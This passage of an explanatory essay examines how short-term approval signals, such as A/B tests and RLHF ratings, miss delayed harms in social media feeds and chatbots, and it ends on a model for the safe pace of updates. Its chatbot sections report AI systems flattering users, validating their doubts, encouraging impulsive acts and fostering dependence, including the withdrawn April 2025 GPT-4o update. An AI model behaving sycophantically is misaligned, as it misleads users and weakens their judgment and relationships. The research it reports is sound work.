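Companies also miss changes in what people post, because an A/B test splits viewers into groups while creators keep posting to both. If a new ranking favors angry posts, creators will mostly learn to write them after the company has launched it for everyone, when no group is left for comparison. Creators do adapt. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for American identity groups. They mainly reposted material that had already done well.

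### Two long experiments

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people who see many bad ads learn to ignore ads. A longer A/B test could not answer this by itself, because showing more ads directly changes the number of clicks, and this effect is large and varies with the seasons, which hides any slow change in the users.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated users' immediate response to ads from what they learned over time. They showed two groups different ads, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also gave the new version to a fresh random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but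 didn't have months of experience with them.

The team tracked ten system changes in this way. In each group, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that this benefited both the business and users.

*Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook's analysts on a year-long test they ran in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Visits fell at first but recovered over the following months, and after a year these users were using Facebook more than the comparison group. If the company had stopped the test after two weeks, it would have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces usage.

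More recent results on ads are less favorable to the idea that showing fewer of them pays off. Facebook kept a random group of users free of ads for nine years. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued the service, in a sample of 53,083. In a Facebook experiment with 1,810 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of ads and found that time on the platform rose by only 6%. Google's users may have reacted more strongly because a bad search ad wastes a click, while Facebook users can scroll past a bad ad.

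Meta still reports benefits from sending fewer notifications. Its *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer notifications a day and gets a higher share of them clicked. But that share can rise just because the system drops the notifications people were least likely to click, so it is much weaker evidence than a year of usage data.

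### How often the long run reverses the short run

The specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that reversals like the one in Facebook's notification test are rare, and that publications exaggerate them because they make good stories. When Netflix researchers looked back at 200 tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers searched their records in 2012 and found no significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction.

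The known exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including the ones that push down clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

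The 95% figure is good evidence that two weeks of usage predicts two months of usage. But the decision would have changed in ten of the 200 tests, and two months is short compared with the two years that Facebook's clickbait result took. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so they rarely learn whether a bad start would have turned into a gain. The bigger limitation is that all these outcomes measure only usage. A change that makes people watch more in week two and still more in month six counts as a success at both points, even if they wish they had watched less.

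### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even at a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been a safe choice.

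In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's view counts as what the user really wants. An item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still has a use for more. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but with probability *p* each item tempts the impulsive side into one more. The expected length of a session, in items, is

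1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected net value to the user is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first part covers the time the user wanted to spend and the second covers the time after that. If the net value would be negative, the reflective side does not open the app. The table shows four versions of a feed with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
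|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

In an A/B test on session length, the interesting feed and the tempting feed would both look 50% better than the original, even though the interesting feed nearly doubles the value to the user and the tempting feed removes three quarters of it. The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", where engagement rises steadily and then the heaviest users suddenly leave.

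A real company cannot set *p* and *q* separately, because it can only choose from the content that exists, and each change in the mix affects several of these quantities at once. Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of possible mixes the content manifold. They prove that moving in some directions within it raises both engagement and welfare, while moving in others raises engagement but lowers welfare. The company needs information besides engagement to know which is happening. The model is a simplification, since people don't divide neatly into two selves and an impulsive choice can be a good one.

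### Retention and habit

Many companies check engagement against retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Jonathan Stray, who helped organize the platform workshops, explains the reasoning in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*: people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

Users who keep coming back are probably getting some value, but retention does not show how much. In the table, the user keeps coming back while the value of a session falls from 4 to 1, and leaves only when it would drop below zero. This assumes the user judges the value correctly and can act on that judgment. Someone with a strong habit may stay even when the value is negative, as many smokers kept buying cigarettes.

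An experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) provides evidence that social media use is partly habit. They paid people to use social media less for a few weeks, and these people kept using it less after the payments stopped. Other participants could limit their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The economists also estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on their model of behavior, while the lasting drop in use was measured directly in the experiment.

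Retention becomes even less trustworthy when a company optimizes it. In 2025 Pinterest tested a ranking designed to get people to return to images they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved images rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Going back to a saved recipe is a fairly good sign that it was useful, but one of the specialists in Sigerson and colleagues described how such a measure can go wrong. If a company notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, activity on that day will go up but will no longer predict much about day 60.

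### When the feed changes what people want

Ranking formulas usually treat a user's tastes as fixed, and this can defeat an attempt to reduce harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users can find them by looking for themselves. The platform gives its feed a score of P(click) − *λ* × P(harm), where *λ* sets how heavily harm counts. A user who ignores the recommendations picks something harmful with probability *a*, so P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × *a*. Substituting this gives

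score = (1 + *λa*) × P(click) − *λa*.

If *a* is fixed, the feed with the most clicks scores highest whatever the value of *λ*, so increasing the penalty for harm doesn't change which feed is best.

The result changes once tastes drift towards whatever people consume. For example, a platform may never recommend videos that promote starvation, but if it fills the feed of a teenager who likes diet videos with strict diets, she may become more likely to search for starvation videos herself, so *a* now depends on the recommendations. The best feed may then have to give up some clicks. Chee and colleagues tested this with simulated users and real data on films. Methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77% better than those that did not, on a measure combining clicks and harm.

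The recommender changes too, as one short-video platform found when it tried to get people off the app at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed a random group of users short videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped, probably because people enjoyed watching the celebrities and the algorithm learned to keep showing them similar videos. Luo and colleagues see this partly as an improvement in matching people with content they like, but it worked against the campaign's purpose.

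### Asking people what they want

If behavior is a poor guide to what users value, companies can ask them directly. In a 2022 Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people looked at tweets the engagement algorithm had chosen for them and said whether they wanted more of that type. Their ratings were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items and trained models to predict how other users would answer.

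These predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. Surveys can still help. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

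Settings such as "see less like this" give clearer information, but only a few percent of people use them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. Neither number measures what people want, because both depend on the default Meta chose.

Tools outside the company's control are another option. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, simulated YouTube users over 30 rounds of recommendations. In one comparison, the share of harmful videos rose by 0.6 percentage points without a tool and fell by 0.9 points when a tool moved such videos down the list. Simulated users cannot get bored or regret anything, so the study tests exposure but does not measure wellbeing. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without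 Reducing Engagement* reports that researchers achieved both by re-ranking real people's feeds for six months.

Companies can also have trained raters judge the quality of posts, or keep a holdout group on an older version for a year or more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a set of proposals by researchers and technologists, combines several of these methods. Platforms would have to:

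- publish the data and weights behind their rankings, and the measures they use to judge their product teams;
- let users choose between recommender systems, at least one of them built for long-term value, and give minors such a system by default;
- run holdout experiments of at least 12 months continuously, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

The institute defines long-term value by people's considered, forward-looking preferences, and treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a feed is failing. It prefers this approach to laws that require chronological feeds. When nearly chronological feeds were tried in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%, respectively.

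A year-long holdout would have caught the notification effect, but it might have been too short to catch the clickbait effect, which Facebook found after two years. Whether such a holdout catches other effects depends on what the company measures. *Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025), by two of the institute's staff, says companies would have an incentive to show that users who got the year's updates are more satisfied and more likely to stay. Satisfaction is a useful measure here, but people can also stay out of habit. The proposals let each platform choose its own measure of long-term value, so auditors would also have to judge that choice.

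### The dispute over wellbeing

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in mental illness among teenagers. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, replied in *Nature* that the research mostly shows correlations, and that young people who are already unwell may use social media more.

Experiments avoid that problem, and the effects they find are small. In the largest, which had more than 35,000 participants, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Both the Facebook and Instagram groups felt somewhat better. According to Northeastern University, the benefit of deactivating Facebook was about 15% of that of an average psychological treatment, and the benefit of deactivating Instagram was about 22%. People spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so giving up social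 media altogether might help more.

Changing what people see in a feed affects their wellbeing less than quitting the feed does. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, compared them with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in wellbeing. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, so the result is decent evidence that the change had little average effect within six months.

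However, a small average effect can hide a larger harm to a minority of users. If a change harmed one user in ten by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. Six-month trials in adults are also weak evidence about a child who starts at eleven and continues through school. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that trials on individuals miss effects on whole groups. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still on the app, whereas a class that quits together might start meeting in person. These are good reasons to distrust a null result, but they do not show that the harm exists. Anyone who believes in large long-term harm still needs evidence for it, and a company that denies the harm could help settle the question by publishing the results of its long holdouts.

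### What courts have decided

Courts have begun to rule on these harms while researchers still disagree about them. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a New Mexico verdict came the day before. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to 1290 WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta has long rejected the word "addiction". In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), wrote that people can also have problematic relationships with televisions and phones. The verdict and the small effects found in experiments can both be right, because the jury was deciding one woman's case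 and did not have to estimate the effect on an average user.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about its average monthly revenue in 2025, to settle claims by 47 states. A federal judge approved the deal, and a separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The settlement ended a federal trial in its second week, before the jury decided whether Meta's design had harmed children. It came five years after newspapers began publishing Meta's internal research and three years after the first 29 states sued.

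*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta must make for children, including a hard cap on daily time, no push notifications during school hours and limits on like counts. Facebook's year-long test suggests that sending fewer notifications can leave users more satisfied. Hiding like counts has less support. In an internal Instagram study, it reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% and had no measurable effect on general wellbeing.

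## Checking rater approval against later wellbeing in chatbots

Social media companies usually judge a change after about two weeks. Chatbot developers train their models on judgments that take a few minutes, but people then use those models for months for advice, work or company. Researchers have recently begun to follow chatbot users for weeks at a time, so they can now compare what people liked at first with what happened to them later.

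### What a rater cannot know

In RLHF, a rater picks the better of two replies within minutes, and the reward model turns many such choices into a score *r* for each reply. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

The developer adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices. If raters pick a comforting reply over a blunt one 60% of the time, the comforting reply scores about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards comforting replies.

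Nothing that happens to the user afterwards can change that 0.4. Hiring more raters would only measure the 60% more precisely. When the rater chooses, nobody knows:

- whether the user will follow the advice, and how it will turn out;
- whether she will be back tomorrow with the same worry;
- whether she will be able to do the task herself next time;
- whether she would otherwise have asked a friend;
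- what the advice will do to somebody else, such as the other person in a quarrel;
- whether she will still like the chatbot's manner after a hundred conversations.

*Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking what a romantic interest's silence means. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. Repeated for weeks, it can stop the person from facing the situation, but a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to give the answer a low score. Even if the developer later learned that the person regretted those weeks, it would be hard to say which replies deserved a lower score.

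### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them more than the facts warranted. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the episode first in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

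The update combined several changes, some of which affected the model's memory and how recent its data was. Another added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of the expert staff who spend time talking to each new model said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process included no test for it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to a few people's impressions and released the update.

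The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All four parts of detection latency fell within five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have talked to the flattering version in that time.

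This update was unusually easy to correct quickly because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, millions of people were reading the replies, and OpenAI had an older version ready. If the update had instead made people slightly worse at settling quarrels, nobody would have known so soon. A longer A/B test might not have helped, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery can raise all three.

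OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over negative staff impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not say over what period it would measure satisfaction.

### What one conversation can change

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) measured approval and a possible harm in the same conversation. The researchers first tested 11 leading models and found that these endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models' answers contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases.

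In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would favor the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

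The researchers asked their questions right after the chat, so they measured whether people intended to apologize, not whether they did. The result may also depend on which model the sycophantic one is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that took no side. Among its 1,099 participants, those who had one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic model didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Perhaps people mainly miss out on the pushback a franker adviser would give.

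This fault may be easy to reduce. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical by telling it to start its output with the words "wait a minute".

### How approval changes in a month

A trial in Britain tested whether first impressions of a chatbot last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary its warmth and randomly assigned each person one of five levels. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal.

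After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. People found the two about equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared them on the first day, as in RLHF, would have overestimated the engagement gap a month later by a factor of almost three.

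Users of the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month even as they felt less understood. In 23% of all participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. This is their least certain result because it relies on each person's trend over only four weeks. The researchers also set the schedule, so participants could not show dependence by increasing their use of the chatbot.

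One month was enough to reveal much of the error in the first day's ratings. This is encouraging for a developer deciding how long to wait, because some late signals about chatbots arrive far sooner than those about cigarettes or trans fats.

### Loneliness and other people

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, whom they randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support might do harm. At the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They were also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask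 friends and family, although they spent just as much time with other people.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

A chatbot may affect people's social lives without flattering them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after they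 could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. The researchers found no change in how long people worked.

Zhao and colleagues found one effect only at the follow-up, two weeks after the ban ended. By then, people who had stopped for 14 days felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others did. There had been no significant difference on the day the ban ended.

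The study's evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers designed it to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and estimates much smaller than a study was designed to detect tend to be exaggerated. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. Participants knew which group they were in. The researchers recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so the most attached users probably stayed away.

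*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported more mixed results from a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialized less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

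People who talked to ChatGPT by voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. Those who discussed personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All of these differences were tiny. Fang and colleagues also adjusted them for time spent chatting, which people chose after being randomly assigned to groups, so the results are weaker evidence than a plain comparison of the groups would be.

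In the trial's most worrying result, people who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This correlation doesn't show that chatting caused the harm, since someone whose best friend moves away in the second week may feel lonelier and chat more for that reason. In the later American experiment, heavy users gained no more from stopping than light users did, which is some evidence against a simple effect of hours spent. People who had been using ChatGPT longest gained the most.

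### Following advice without feeling better

If a chatbot's advice is as good as people think, those who take it should end up better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even for the most serious problems, 62% said they had.

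People took the model's advice, but it made them no happier than chatting about hobbies did. Discussing a problem left them feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies, though this difference had gone by the follow-up. The advice was rarely bad. A filter caught potentially harmful content in only 0.09% of the model's messages and replaced it before anyone saw it.

Other trials also found little effect on general wellbeing or mood:

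| Study | Last measurement | Comparison | Difference in wellbeing or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | After 4 weeks of use | Warm or cold chatbot | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks after one chat | Personal problem or hobbies | −0.02 on a combined score (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | After 3 weeks of use | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | No significant difference |
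| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks after the ban ended | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 0.065 standard deviations higher after 14 days, not significant |

The first two intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect, good or bad, within a month. Only the last comparison was between using AI and giving it up. In the others, both groups talked to a chatbot, so any harm or benefit common to all chatbots would not appear as a difference between them.

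Some evidence also points to benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, students with the app did better than others on some positive emotions but not on negative ones. In the British advice trial, people whose chatbot knew their personal details felt slightly better at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness, and suggest that people who already have some friends may gain the most.

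### Evidence that covers a year

None of these trials followed people for much more than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more for companionship had lower wellbeing later and spent less time with other people. Only 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but such a correction depends on assumptions about why people left. The study was also not an experiment, so the results may partly reflect unhappy people seeking out companions.

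The longest study of lost skills, by Ehsan and colleagues, ran for a year in a hospital. Denton and colleagues cite it as evidence that expertise gradually eroded, but its interviews can't show that. The worry is still serious, because clinicians need that expertise to notice when the AI's plan is wrong.

### The argument about alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that training on immediate preferences pushes chatbots in a harmful direction. People feel the benefits of comfort, company, confidence and reduced effort during a conversation, so their ratings reflect them. Training on those ratings rewards these benefits but doesn't account for harms that build up over many conversations and may affect how people think, get on with others, handle their emotions and see themselves.

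Some harms could also fall on society. For example, people who ask a chatbot instead of working things out may add less to the shared knowledge that other people and future AI systems learn from. Some developers train models on written principles as well as ratings, but Denton and colleagues say that developers still mostly apply these principles to single replies.

There is good evidence that immediate ratings reward the wrong things to some degree. Cheng's participants preferred the version that made them less willing to apologize, the British users' early enthusiasm for warmth faded, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal probably contributed to a model it had to withdraw. The evidence that training on immediate ratings causes lasting harm is much weaker. To test it, researchers could train one chatbot on first-day ratings and another on ratings from a month later, then follow the users of both.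 None of the trials described here did that.

Better training would also leave some of the possible harm in place. Someone who gets a correct recipe from ChatGPT, without flattery, still doesn't phone an aunt to ask for one, so the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found might remain even if every rater could perfectly foresee a response's long-term effects.

*Position*, which Ashton Anderson and three colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, more modestly proposes that companies keep their ordinary chatbots for coding and similar work and offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. The cheapest way to train it would be to reward features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out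 would cost more, and asking people weeks later which conversations they regret would cost the most. The two cheaper methods would give the developer new proxies to optimize, so they would need to be checked periodically against people's later reports of regret.

### Small effects and rare harms

A critic could accept all these findings but object that the effects are too small to matter. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the average user of the sycophantic chatbot would be about as satisfied with their social life as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that small effects become important across hundreds of millions of users. That gives companies and regulators a good reason to care, but the effect on the average user is still small unless it grows with time. A three-week trial cannot show whether it does.

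Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the average hid a badly affected minority. They found that the effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties, agreeable people or people who already trusted AI, which makes a large vulnerable group with those traits less likely.

A trial provides little evidence about rare disasters. *Position* collects reports of people who slid into delusions over days or weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, some of whom were hospitalized. If none of the 2,000 people in a trial came to such harm, the risk could still be 1.5 in 1,000 by the rule of three. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people. Case reports may therefore be the first evidence of such harm, as they were for thalidomide.

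It is also hard to attribute an effect to one feature of a chatbot. Researchers can isolate a trait's effect by varying only that trait and assigning participants at random, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. But a commercial update changes many things at once, and even OpenAI, with full access to its own model, could say only that several changes "may have played a part".

### Who decides what is good for the user

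Training for long-term wellbeing requires someone to decide what wellbeing is, and people disagree about that. A chatbot that withholds comfort for the user's own good could easily become preachy. A user may knowingly accept a little more loneliness for an assistant that saves hours of work, and it is not obvious that a company should overrule that choice.

*Position* tries to avoid this by leaving the choice to users. They could ask the chatbot to carry out their requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. It would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and they could always overrule it. However, an optional mode may not reach the people who would benefit most. More than half of Ibrahim's participants chose the sycophantic version after trying the others, and few social media users change a default setting. Companies also chose the present default when they decided to train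 on quick approval, so it isn't neutral.

Asking users again later is less paternalistic than deciding for them. In the British trial, the people who found the warm versions less engaging after a month were the same people who had liked them on the first day. A developer who relied on the later ratings would still be following users' own judgment, based on more experience. But a month of use can change what people want. Interest in having an AI companion in the future was about 6 points out of 100 higher among those who had used a warm version than among those who had used a cold one. Later approval is also an imperfect guide if the product itself created the demand.

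Slowing down avoids much of this difficulty. A company can hold back an update until it has a month of ratings without preaching to anyone or refusing any request. Its users keep their current version for longer, and the drawback is that any real improvements reach them later.

### Models replaced before the results arrive

In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. Zhao's first participants gave up AI in May 2026, and the results came out in November. At that rate, OpenAI would have released two or three updates in between. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A year-long survey would span five major updates, and if users' wellbeing fell, nobody could tell which version was responsible.

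Late evidence about chatbots goes out of date because companies keep changing their models, so it could be worth waiting for if the models stayed the same for longer. Doctors could link DES to cancers that appeared twenty years later partly because the drug had stayed the same. If its makers had altered the molecule every ten weeks, a woman who remembered taking DES could not have told her daughter's doctor which version she had taken.

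Studying traits instead of versions would make the results last longer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior and found that the scores rose over that period. They placed these models on the same scale as the five versions in their trial. The median 2025 model was moderately warm, somewhat below the level at which attachment peaked. A developer could score a new model this way before release and use the trial to predict how attached people will become. The prediction will be wrong if people react differently to warmth in a more capable model, or if the harm comes from a trait nobody has measured.

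## Calculating how fast is too fast

OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o at a pace of five a year. Whether that is too fast depends on how much a developer can safely change before learning what the changes did. Developers can use this to calculate a maximum pace.

### The basic limit

Let *v* be the optimization speed, here the amount a product changes per week, and let *L* be the detection latency in weeks. At any moment, the newest version whose late effects the company has checked is *L* weeks old. The product has changed by *v* × *L* since then, and all of that change is unverified. If the company can tolerate at most *D* of it, then

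*v* ≤ *D*/*L*.

This is a simple derivation from distance equals speed times time, not an established theorem. The result is only as reliable as the three numbers used to calculate it.

Suppose the homework company releases one update a week, and pupils must use the helper for 26 weeks before a test shows any loss of algebra skill. If the company notices and responds immediately, *L* is 26 weeks. By the time the first update's effect is visible, the company has released 26 updates. If each could lower skill by up to 0.01 standard deviations, and the schools would accept a total loss of 0.1, then *D* is ten updates. The company may therefore release at most one update every 2.6 weeks, so its current pace is 2.6 times too fast.

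The schools had to choose that 0.1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance at what point optimizing a proxy starts to do damage. If so, *D* has to be based on how much loss people could bear.

Adding up the harm of 26 updates assumes that they all push in the same direction. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, so 26 of them would typically move the product only about as far as five updates in the same direction (√26 ≈ 5). But the pupils' ratings reward the same thing every week, so the worst case is realistic here. The calculation also assumes that harm comes in small steps. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did its damage in one step, so limiting the number of people who received it would have helped, but counting updates would not.

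The limit also depends on the time between checks. If the company looks at late results only every *P* weeks, the newest checked version can be up to *L* + *P* weeks old, so the limit becomes *D*/(*L* + *P*).

Pupils are also exposed to the changes as they accumulate. If the damage from an update grows in proportion to the time a pupil spends using it, the total damage by week *L* is proportional to *vL*². Doubling the latency then doubles the unverified change but quadruples the damage.

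### Twenty-six suspects

When the test results finally fall, any one of the 26 updates, or any combination, could be the cause. The company can't tell which from its records, because every pupil received the same updates in the same order. It could remove half the updates for some pupils, wait another 26 weeks, and keep halving the list of possible causes. If exactly one update did the harm, this would take five rounds, or two and a half years. If all 26 contributed equally, the search would probably fail, because each effect alone would be too small to detect. Undoing all 26 is quick, but it also removes the good ones.

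Automated methods have the same difficulty. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how a platform can restrict access to the regions of its system, such as groups of content, where delayed harm arose. The method needs a rule for deciding which region caused the harm. The paper suggests dividing the blame among several regions and keeping logs that people can audit, and warns that overly broad regions cause the platform to suppress harmless material too.

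### How 26 weeks becomes a year

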